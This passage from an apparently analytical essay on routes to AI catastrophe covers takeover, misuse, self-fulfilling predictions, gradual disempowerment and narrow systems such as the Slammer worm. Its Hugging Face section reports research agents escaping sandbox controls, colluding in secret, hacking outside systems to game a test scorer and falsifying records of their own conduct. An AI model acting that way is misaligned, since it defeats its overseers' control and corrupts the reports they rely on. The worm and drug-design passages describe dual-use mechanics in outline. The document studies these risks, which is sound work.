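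Both sides sometimes argue about an agent whose goals are drawn at random from all possible goals. Bales and colleagues report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's complaint that this is the wrong question, because safety depends on the goals that future systems actually have, which developers, data and training methods will shape. They apply the same criticism to a sceptic, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose negative results also assume random desires. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) similarly argues that an AI might model the world so differently from us that it would not pursue any familiar kind of power, or would find kinds that nobody had thought to guard. That seems less likely for systems that learn mostly from human writing.

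Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it from others. When deferential friends order a pizza together, each has absolute power over the toppings, since the others would go along with any suggestion. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An AI therefore has a motive to disempower people only if its goals conflict with theirs, and instrumental convergence alone doesn't guarantee a conflict.

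### How much breadth is enough

Breadth affects both sides of this dispute because an agent's chance of gaining power depends on which skills it has. Bales and colleagues suggest that what matters is "supercapability", which means being highly capable at various tasks that help in gaining power and doesn't assume a unified general intelligence. *Where are the red lines for AI?* also lists breadth among the properties that could make an AI dangerous before it reaches AGI, because a system that works in more domains can behave in unforeseen ways in more places. Neither source specifies how many domains are enough, so it helps to compare three systems.

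A Go program doesn't meet the requirements of the argument for AI takeover, because playing Go brings little power and the program models only the board. Both would still be true if it were a thousand times better at Go.

A superhuman hacking agent that knows nothing else is a harder case. Hacking is on Carlsmith's list, so the agent might literally meet his definition of advanced capability, and it plans. It might seize thousands of machines and defend them against other programs. But it would lack strategic awareness and be easy to surprise, because it would not know that a company can disconnect a building or that a government can pass a law. It could still do terrible damage, but that is a different route to catastrophe from takeover. Such an agent may also be unrealistic, since many break-ins depend on tricking somebody. To be better than the best human hackers, it would probably have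 to know something about people, which would make it less narrow than described.

An agent that is strong in hacking, persuasion and planning passes all three of Carlsmith's tests. It can steal money, recruit help and foresee resistance, though it may know no medicine and write poetry badly. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, its breadth would be about level 3, where they already place ChatGPT-3.5. If this is right, AI systems had enough breadth for takeover some time ago, but they lacked expert skill in the right areas and a reason to use it.

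The forum essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a threshold of this kind, which is the arrival of "strategically superhuman" agents that are better than the best groups of humans at taking strategic action in the real world. They would need the skills of top chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting people and groups, persuading them, building coalitions, and making multi-year plans that can survive changed circumstances. Comparing an agent with groups is a sensible correction to Carlsmith's definition, because an AI that beats the best individual strategist could still lose to an army or a company.

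Commenters on the essay found its threshold hard to pin down. People will have AI tools of their own, so the standard for beating them will keep rising and an agent might never reach it. One commenter also asked why a brilliant strategist on a laptop with no money should worry anyone. The essay's author replied that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, because the term refers to what an agent can do in its actual situation. That answer is consistent, but it makes the threshold depend on both an agent's skill and what its situation allows. Whether an agent has crossed it could then depend on how much money it has, which no test of the model alone would reveal.

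*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that AGI is the wrong concept for the most dangerous systems because it ignores how other agents affect what an AI can do. The paper proposes replacing it with "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. It counts an AI as dangerous if the AI has high power-intelligence and is in a relationship with others that might give it an incentive to harm them. The paper examines relationships of competition, dependence and complementarity.

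The idea of power-intelligence explains why the same hacking agent might dominate a world of careless users but achieve little against defenders with equally good AI. It also covers motive, which a list of skills leaves out. An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive and cooperative, and loses that reason once robots can do the work. Power-intelligence is harder to measure than skill, however, because a laboratory can test how well a model hacks before releasing it but can only guess what other agents the model will meet.

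### Buying or borrowing the missing skills

A narrow agent could try to pay for the skills it lacks. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of an AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade someone else to do it. The theorem prover that hires research assistants does the same thing. If every skill were for sale, breadth would hardly matter, and an agent that was good at making money could take over by buying the other skills it needed.

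But an agent also needs skill to buy what it lacks. Suppose that the narrow hacking agent has stolen ten million pounds and needs a warehouse full of computers. It has to realise that it needs a warehouse, find someone to rent it, explain its absence from the signing, notice if the electrician is cheating, and give the neighbours no reason to call the police. These tasks take persuasion and planning skills that it doesn't have. It could hire a manager, but it would still have to choose one and judge whether their advice was any good. So an agent can buy specialised skills much more easily than the general competence needed to use them.

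The hacking agent might get that competence from another AI, by stealing access to a broad language model and asking it what to do next. This is more plausible than hiring a manager, since models answer quickly, cost little and can be questioned at length. Together, the two systems would form a broad agent of the kind Carlsmith describes in his company example. Whether that agent would be dangerous depends on the language model, which might refuse, give harmless advice or alert its developer. The hacking agent would also have to know enough to ask for help. A person could connect the two systems deliberately, but would then be supplying part of the plan.

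An AI could also get help from copies of itself. Software is easy to copy, so a large number of cooperating AIs could gain power even if no single one was remarkable, a possibility Bales and colleagues call "supernumerosity". Copies add labour and speed but little breadth, because they all lack the same abilities.

An AI that buys goods or services from people also depends on them. If enough electricians and landlords stopped working with it at once, the takeover attempt would fail. An AI could perhaps gain power with three or four skills and other people's help, but to keep that power permanently it would need to replace or control those people. Carlsmith's fifth premise, about humans permanently losing power, therefore probably requires more breadth than his fourth.

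### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable, unreleased research model.

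METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had a task that an unintended fault in the test had made impossible. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

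This is what we would expect from instrumental convergence. The agents sought allies, information, internet access and control over records, all of which are useful to an agent that wants to pass a test. Nobody had given them a goal of gaining power. Some also researched how to alter the records of their own behaviour, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Carlsmith's list of power-seeking behaviour includes breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, coordinating illicitly with other AI systems and misleading people.

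The incident also bears on Thorstad's objection, because the agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. GPT-4o's good answer about the tumours is less reassuring because a system can know that something is out of bounds and still do it. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one agent that decided not to take part after judging another agent's conduct malicious. The UK AI Security Institute also recorded unsanctioned actions in only 10 of its 122 test runs, 19 actions in total, which suggests that such behaviour is far from universal. That 8% rate shouldn't be assumed to hold elsewhere, but if it did, a company that ran 10,000 agents would see unsanctioned actions in about 820 of them.

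The agents were only trying to pass a test. METR's main findings show no sign that they wanted power over people or had a use for it after the test. Carlsmith notes, in discussing short-term objectives, that a system with such a goal has less reason to hold on to power than one whose goal never ends. The agents also had limited strategic awareness. They saw that other people's systems could help them, but didn't realize that they didn't need the help. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check, so much of their effort was unnecessary.

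The agents' short-term goals are less reassuring than they would be in a single agent. When new agents started, they found the message board and took up work that others had begun, sometimes with notes from an earlier agent on the same task. The project could therefore outlast the agents in it, provided that new ones kept arriving with similar goals. Some agents even ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some of those agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have acted because they thought they had little to lose, rather than out of loyalty to a larger cause. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises concern the combined effect of many systems, so a takeover would not require any one of them to have a lasting ambition. But it would require their short-term goals to keep serving the same end long after a given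 test ended, and this incident lasted only days.

METR's investigators had six days on site and more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also missed a small fraction of the activity. Their report can't establish why the agents under investigation behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough answer would need access to the models and their training data, and ideally experiments that remove parts of the data to see what changes. Without that work, we can't tell whether the behaviour reflects a deep tendency in the models or mostly the odd conditions of an impossible hacking test. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot". That is a fair judgement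 about control. For the takeover argument, the incident supports the claim that capable agents will seek some kinds of power to complete an assigned task, but it leaves open whether they would seek lasting power over humanity.

### The requirement profile for takeover

AI takeover requires more of the AI than most other routes to catastrophe do, but less of people. No human has to want a takeover; developers only have to build and deploy systems capable of it for ordinary commercial reasons, and then fail to correct them in time.

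| Head | What takeover requires of the AI | What the July 2026 agents had |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Several skills that bring power, and a working knowledge of people and institutions; not every human skill | Probably enough, though the attack drew mainly on computing skills |
| Capability | Enough, in those skills, to beat organised human groups that may have AI tools of their own | Enough to compromise systems at two AI companies |
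| Goals | Objectives of the system's own that conflict with ours, that lasting power would serve, and that nothing else it values would hold back | An assigned test, which they pursued in unauthorised ways |
| Autonomy | Long periods of action without human approval, and eventually against human opposition | Several days of unapproved action |
| Affordances | Some way to affect the world at the start, from which it can gain others | Restricted access, from which they reached the internet |

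## Catastrophe from general systems without goals of their own

AI could cause a catastrophe without taking over, so a general system with no objectives of its own could still be dangerous. This could happen if a person gave it an objective, if people acted on its predictions, or if it did so much of society's work that nobody needed people any more.

### When a person supplies the plan

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the story of an AI that aims to make as many paper clips as possible and works out for itself that it could turn people into paper clips too. In an altered version without agency, the AI is superb at organising production but has no strategy of its own. A person who wants power breaks a plan into steps that the AI can carry out, decides what to do at each turning point, hides the operation and buys more computers as it grows. Humanity ends up dead or powerless, except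 perhaps for that person. The AI meets only the first of Carlsmith's three conditions, advanced capability, while the person does the planning and understands why power is useful.

A more realistic version involves an intelligence agency with an AI that is excellent at hacking, manipulation and strategic analysis. The agency's staff choose the targets and decide when to act, just as people supplied the strategy for Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. But this AI presumably knows a great deal about power, so the staff aren't the only source of strategic understanding. This makes the argument stronger, because it then applies even to an AI that understands strategy, as long as the AI uses that knowledge only when asked.

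One objection is that the person and the AI together form an agent that meets all three conditions. Carlsmith already counts a group of programs as one system if they jointly pursue an objective, and replacing one program with a person seems a small change. On this view, a catastrophe of this kind still needs agency, and the altered story only changes where that agency is located.

Defenders of the story reply that the location matters for prevention, detection and scale. Governments can use laws, police and access controls to prevent misuse, whereas preventing a takeover requires engineers to solve unsolved technical problems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly recommends checking customers' identities to guard against intentional harm. People who direct an AI also have to send it instructions and move money, which leaves traces. And one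 person can direct only a limited number of systems.

The point about prevention is convincing. The other two are weaker. An AI that replaces accomplices also removes the people most likely to talk, and a person can get around the limit on scale by telling one AI agent to direct the others, although the AI then does some of the planning, which brings the scenario closer to Carlsmith's. The objection is right that something has to supply the agency, but someone who tests only the AI for goals will miss the danger when a person supplies it.

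Misuse of this kind is less clearly an existential catastrophe. A person who seized power through obedient AI systems would still grow old, and everyone else's loss of power would be permanent only if successors or the systems themselves kept the regime in place.

### What breadth adds to misuse

Misuse doesn't require a general AI, since a specialised scientific model could supply the one skill that an attacker lacks. But a general assistant can help at many stages of a plan. Suppose that a plan has five stages and that an unaided person has a 30% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is

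$$0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%.$$

A narrow tool that raises the chance at one stage to 90% triples this to about 0.73%. A general assistant that raises the chance at every stage to only 60% increases it to

$$0.6^5 \approx 7.8\%,$$

or 32 times the original figure. Modest help everywhere can therefore matter more than excellent help in one place.

The calculation assumes that the stages are independent and that the assistant can help with all of them. If one stage requires a material that the person can't get, advice on the other four won't make the plan work. If one stage is nearly impossible without a specialist, a narrow tool for that stage could matter more than anything else. Breadth is most dangerous when a plan consists of many moderately difficult steps.

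### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do practical laboratory work. The study, run in the summer of 2025, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

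The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. It was completed by 4 of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference far too small to show that the models helped or hurt. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without, so they overestimated both how many participants would succeed and how much AI would help them.

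The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have been slightly harmful or quite helpful, but they probably didn't improve success more than 2.6-fold.

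This fits the idea that a general assistant helps at many stages, but the help didn't make complete success more common. One reason may be that beginners couldn't tell when a model was wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants with models came to think the models helped less than they had expected, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

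So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Given the internet group's completion rate, Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old. And the participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

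We also can't estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe from the trial. The participants did the tasks separately in a fully equipped laboratory. They didn't have to find a laboratory, obtain materials secretly, combine the steps into one project or harm anyone. An attack would depend on the rare person who wants mass death and can do all of this, and we can't infer much about that person from the average beginner.

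### Persuasion in text

Language models have done much better at persuasion, which requires no physical work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

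The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also outperformed ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional fundraisers by 5.9.

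Most of the debaters returned for two days of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by about 4 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, which cut the number of factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how many claims it makes rather than from any special insight into people.

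In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that used to collect money for the charity raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

These results don't depend on the AI having aims. The researchers told each model what to argue for and which strategy to use, as a political campaign or a fraudster might. The same systems would have argued the other side if asked, so whoever writes the instructions largely controls their influence. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies also have some control, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

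But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and neither they nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. If 5% of a country's voters had one such conversation and kept the 1.9-point shift, average opinion would move by about a tenth of a point. That could matter in a very close vote but is far from a catastrophe. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

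The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they mostly had nothing at stake. Persuading a guard to open a door or an officer to join a coup is a different task, and the guard's or officer's colleagues may argue against it. The experiments show that a general model can be better than experts at a skill on Carlsmith's list without pursuing power, but they don't show how much power someone could gain by using such a model.

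### Predictions that come true because people believe them

An AI can also affect the world when people use it only to predict what will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers and can repay 300 of them at short notice. In a normal month, 50 withdraw their savings. Customers ask an AI whether the bank will fail this month. Either answer is likely to turn out right. If the AI answers no, 50 withdraw and the bank almost certainly survives. If it answers yes, 600 withdraw and the bank collapses.

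Suppose that developers reward the AI for accuracy. If it answers no, the bank still has a 2% chance of failing for some other reason, so the answer is right 98% of the time. If it answers yes, the bank fails 99% of the time. An AI that picks the answer most likely to be right will say yes and destroy the bank. It needn't want the bank to fail, since the only goal is the accuracy that its developers wanted.

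This AI has to foresee the effect of its answer, but harm can also occur without foresight. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated companies whose profits rise when investors read an optimistic forecast. If nobody sees the forecast, one of the companies earns 6. If the forecast is public, the company earns

$$F = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6\,o,$$

where $o$ is the forecast profit. A forecast of 6 therefore leads to a profit of 7.8. If developers retrain the system after each forecast to predict the latest profit, the next forecasts will be 7.8, about 8.9 and about 9.5, and they will keep rising towards 10.5. At that point the forecast is perfectly accurate because it has produced the profit it predicts. The system hasn't tried to influence anyone.

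### An oracle that learns only from unread answers

AI safety researchers call a system an "oracle" if it can do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a way to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate the people who read its answers. In a small random share of cases, which they call "erasures", nobody sees the answer. An automated system records it, waits to find out what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

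$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a score that is highest on average when the answer $o$ equals the expected value of the quantity $F$.

Since the oracle earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on readers. If customers ask how likely the bank is to fail, it will report 2%, the chance of failure if nobody hears its answer. In the simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 companies. Its errors fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the published ones. It forecast a profit of 6 for one company, which then earned 7.8 because investors had read the forecast.

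This inaccuracy is useful for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted outcome. Engineers want to know whether a dam will burst if nobody acts so that they can repair it, which makes the oracle's prediction wrong.

The design works only for questions whose answers can be checked later by software that isn't open to manipulation. For example, the oracle can learn to answer well whether a new treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer.

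Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, perhaps only yes or no. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but it doesn't protect the bank, since "yes" is enough to start the run. They warn against asking such an oracle questions whose answers can make an unlikely event likely.

A prediction would have to affect far more than one bank to cause a catastrophe. A general model could do this more easily than a specialised forecaster, because savers, traders and governments might all consult the same model. If two rival governments both got a prediction that war was likely, each might prepare to strike first. But people can ignore a prediction or consult someone else. Companies train chatbots mainly on existing text, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results, so this training probably gives them only a weak incentive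 to make their predictions come true. The mechanism is real, but the examples here are a thought experiment and a toy simulation, and there is much less evidence that it could cause a catastrophe than that misuse could.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious of these arguments, which concerns institutions rather than a single person or answer. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work to function. If AI does the work instead, the second reason disappears and the first weakens with it.

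For more than a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the total. Firms therefore need people as both workers and customers. If firms can get the same work from AI more cheaply, wages fall and people have less money to influence what firms produce. A firm that keeps employing people out of loyalty risks losing to competitors that replace them with AI.

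Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A general strike would quickly ruin a government that gets 80% of its income from taxes on people's work. If 95% came from taxes on AI companies instead, the government could ignore the strike. It could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, with machines that don't.

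Something similar could happen to culture. Ideas that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, which limited the harm they could do. AI systems could keep creating and spreading such ideas even if human communities did not survive.

These changes can reinforce one another. Rich AI companies can lobby governments, and governments can shape what people believe. A remedy in one area can also cause trouble in another. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty but makes people rely on a state that no longer needs them.

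The result might be comfortable at first, with plenty of goods and efficient public services. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", because people remain well off while losing their share of influence. In the worse outcome, "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford land, energy or food because more productive AI operations outbid them.

### Autonomy without an aim of one's own

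Kulveit and colleagues say that this could happen without a deliberate power grab or even "agentic action by AIs". A company might let AI agents choose its suppliers, a ministry might let them draft its rules, and a bank might let them approve its loans. These institutions could drift away from what people want even if every agent followed its instructions exactly and had no other goals.

However, the claim that the argument requires no agency at all seems too strong. AI systems would have to do the work that people used to do, and much of that work requires planning and dealing with obstacles. They would also have to work largely unsupervised, because people who still understood and could reverse every important decision would not have lost their influence. The argument therefore requires AI systems that are highly autonomous and can pursue assigned goals, but they don't need goals of their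 own. Similarly, a person can run a department without supervision and have no ambition to own the company.

Breadth matters more in this argument than in any other. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it may replace people in nearly all mental work. Many narrow systems could in principle do this together, but a general system makes it harder for people to move to new jobs because it can take those jobs too.

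*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents. In that period, some people will lose influence to others, which may look like an ordinary shift in the labour market.

The requirement profiles differ most in breadth and autonomy:

| Head | Misuse | Self-fulfilling prediction | Gradual disempowerment |
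|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One field may be enough, but a broader system can help at more stages | One field may be enough, but a broader system can influence more decisions | Nearly all kinds of work, whether in one system or many |
| Capability | Enough to supply skills that the person lacks | Enough for people to trust its predictions | As good as people at their jobs, or cheaper |
| Goals | The person's | At most, accuracy | Assigned tasks only |
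| Autonomy | Little or none | None beyond answering | High, across much of society |
| Affordances | Showing text, or the tools a person provides | Showing predictions to many people | Those that come with a job, such as spending money or drafting rules |
| What people must do | Want the harm and do the rest of the work | Believe the prediction and act on it | Keep handing over work, and fail to reverse course |

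### Whether people would stop it

The last row contains the main weakness of the gradual argument. The forum essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* contrasts a gradual loss of influence with takeovers and coups, which may become obvious only when it's too late to resist. A slow loss gives people time to understand the problem and respond, and they could use powerful AI to help if it isn't badly misaligned. The essay adds that human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, so handing some decisions to well-behaved AI could increase people's control over what happens to them.

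Jedlička makes a related criticism from sociology, arguing that the gradual scenarios contain many feedback loops that make things worse and none that make them better, so society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. In practice, people who expect to lose their jobs or their vote are likely to organise, and the conflict could begin before AI is able to replace them. Predictions of gradual disempowerment might then help to prevent it, like the warning about the dam.

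Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but think that competition will overcome much of it. A country or company that limits AI to protect people's influence may become poorer and weaker than one that doesn't. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the example also supports the critics. However, smokers and their doctors could still vote throughout those decades, whereas people who are slow to respond to AI may have less power each year.

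Other critics doubt that everyone would lose influence if AI systems do what they are told, since the people who own or command the systems would presumably keep theirs. That would concentrate power among some humans, which might be terrible but isn't the same as humanity losing control. A common proposal is to spread ownership, by giving everyone shares in the whole economy or by taxing AI companies. Defenders reply that it may be hard to design shares that keep tracking such a fast-changing economy. They also point out that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost ground to factory owners.

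This reply shows that today's owners could lose their position, but the aristocrats lost theirs to other people. Humanity as a whole loses out only if the new owners also lose control, either because competition forces them to accept decisions they don't want or because they no longer understand what their systems do. The loss must also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both that people have lost their influence and that they will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A society that leaves most decisions to AI but could still take them back doesn't meet that standard. Gradual disempowerment plausibly explains how people could lose a great deal of influence without a hostile AI, but the case that everyone would lose it permanently is much weaker.

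## Catastrophe from narrow systems

Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can do nearly every job. A system with a single skill could never run an economy or seize a government, but it might still do enormous damage. Some narrow systems, such as computer worms, act by themselves and may do their damage before anyone can react. Others, such as a program that designs molecules, do nothing until a person uses them, so the harm also depends on that person's intentions and abilities.

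### The Slammer worm

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began to spread among computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Few people would call Slammer AI, because it did not learn, but it is a well-documented case of a very narrow program acting alone on a global scale.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs what the worm did from traffic that reached monitored parts of the internet. The worm was 376 bytes long, about as much data as a 60-word message. It picked an internet address at random, sent it one packet that exploited a flaw in the database software, and repeated this for as long as it ran. Slammer didn't have to wait for a reply from each address, as earlier worms did, so it could send packets as fast as the infected machine's connection allowed. Early on, the average copy tried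 about 4,000 addresses a second.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. After about three minutes, the copies were making more than 55 million attempts a second to infect other machines, and growth slowed because parts of the internet couldn't carry any more traffic. Within 10 minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, infected more machines, but the number infected took about 37 minutes to double.

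The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was probably higher, because mistakes in the worm's code for choosing random addresses kept many copies from ever trying the ones the researchers were watching.

The Slammer worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded networks and disabled database servers. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. The worm also interfered with elections. The San Diego Supercomputer Center quotes the researcher Nicholas Weaver as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

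People reacted quickly by human standards, and many sites were blocking Slammer's packets within an hour. This relieved their networks but hardly affected the number of infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every vulnerable machine. Before the flaw became public, Microsoft had released a patch that would have protected those machines. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

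### Why the number of victims has a ceiling

Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, worked out the standard equation for this kind of growth in what he called "late night, hasty math" just after Code Red's main outbreak. Let $N$ be the number of vulnerable machines and $a$ the share of them that the worm has already infected. Let $K$ be the number of victims that one copy finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine it finds is new. There are $aN$ copies at work. Each finds only $K(1-a)$ new victims per hour, because a share $a$ of the machines it reaches already have the worm. In a short time $dt$, the number of infected machines therefore grows by

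$$N\,da = aN \times K(1-a)\,dt,$$

and dividing by $N$ and $dt$ gives the logistic equation,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K a (1-a), \qquad \text{with the solution} \qquad a = \frac{e^{K(t-T)}}{1+e^{K(t-T)}},$$

where $T$ is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. At first $a$ is tiny, $1-a$ is close to 1, and growth is almost exponential. When $a$ reaches 90%, nine out of ten finds are wasted.

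Slammer's speed follows roughly from its design. With about 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one try in 57,000 succeeds. At 4,000 tries a second, each copy infects a new machine about every 14 seconds. Each newly infected machine starts searching too, so the total doubles about every 10 seconds. The researchers measured 8.5 seconds, and a somewhat larger number of vulnerable machines would account for the difference.

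If the doubling had continued for ten minutes, one infected machine would have become more than a billion trillion. It couldn't continue, because Slammer exploited a single flaw and could infect only machines that had it. A faster worm using the same flaw would infect those machines sooner but couldn't infect any others. A system with broader skill could try other ways to spread when one stopped working, so the number of machines it could infect would no longer be fixed.

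Staniford simplified the equation by assuming that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak and that all copies work equally fast. The equation fitted Slammer very well until networks began to fail. The ceiling applies only to infections. A passenger whose flight was cancelled may never have owned a vulnerable computer, so the harm depended on how much else relied on the machines and networks that Slammer disrupted.

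A superhuman Go program is far more capable than the Slammer worm but has done no comparable harm, because it cannot act outside its game. Slammer's author borrowed much of the code and, in the researchers' judgement, had only decent programming skill. The worm was dangerous because it could run on other people's machines without anyone having to approve what it did there. When a program acts by itself, its skill at its one task is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

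### A drug-design program that looked for poisons

A narrow tool has none of the worm's independence. In 2021 or earlier, a conference on chemical and biological threats in Switzerland prompted Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs, to ask how someone could misuse its software. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how researchers changed the settings of the company's program, which proposes new molecules, so that it looked for toxic ones. Tech Brew (2022) reports that the program was producing deadly designs in under six hours.

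Drug companies need programs that predict toxicity so they can avoid it. The experiment showed that such a program can also search for toxicity after a small change. The change required no new AI. The program had no goals of its own, and restoring its settings would have returned it to looking for medicines.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) accurately calls the result a "computational proof". The experiment didn't show that the molecules would be as toxic as the program predicted, or that anyone could make them, store them and use them against people. Some accounts overstated the result. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, introduced it as showing that the model could design thousands of new biochemical weapons at least as toxic as a known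 nerve agent.

Replying to the paper in *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that we already have enough of them. This is a good objection, because someone able to manufacture a chemical weapon could choose a known one, so a list of new designs wouldn't remove the hardest part of the work. New designs might still matter if they made it harder for governments to recognise what someone was trying to make.

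As of 2026, there is little public evidence about how much specialised biological models such as AlphaFold 3 would help an attacker. In the laboratory trial, language models did not help more beginners complete the core tasks, but the models tested were general assistants. A beginner might not know what to ask a specialised tool, while a trained scientist could find it much more useful than a chatbot.

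General models can now do some of the same work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports improved scientific reasoning, and the version for general use has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A company can add such safeguards to a model it runs on its own computers, but it has much less control over a specialised model once other people have a copy.

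### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

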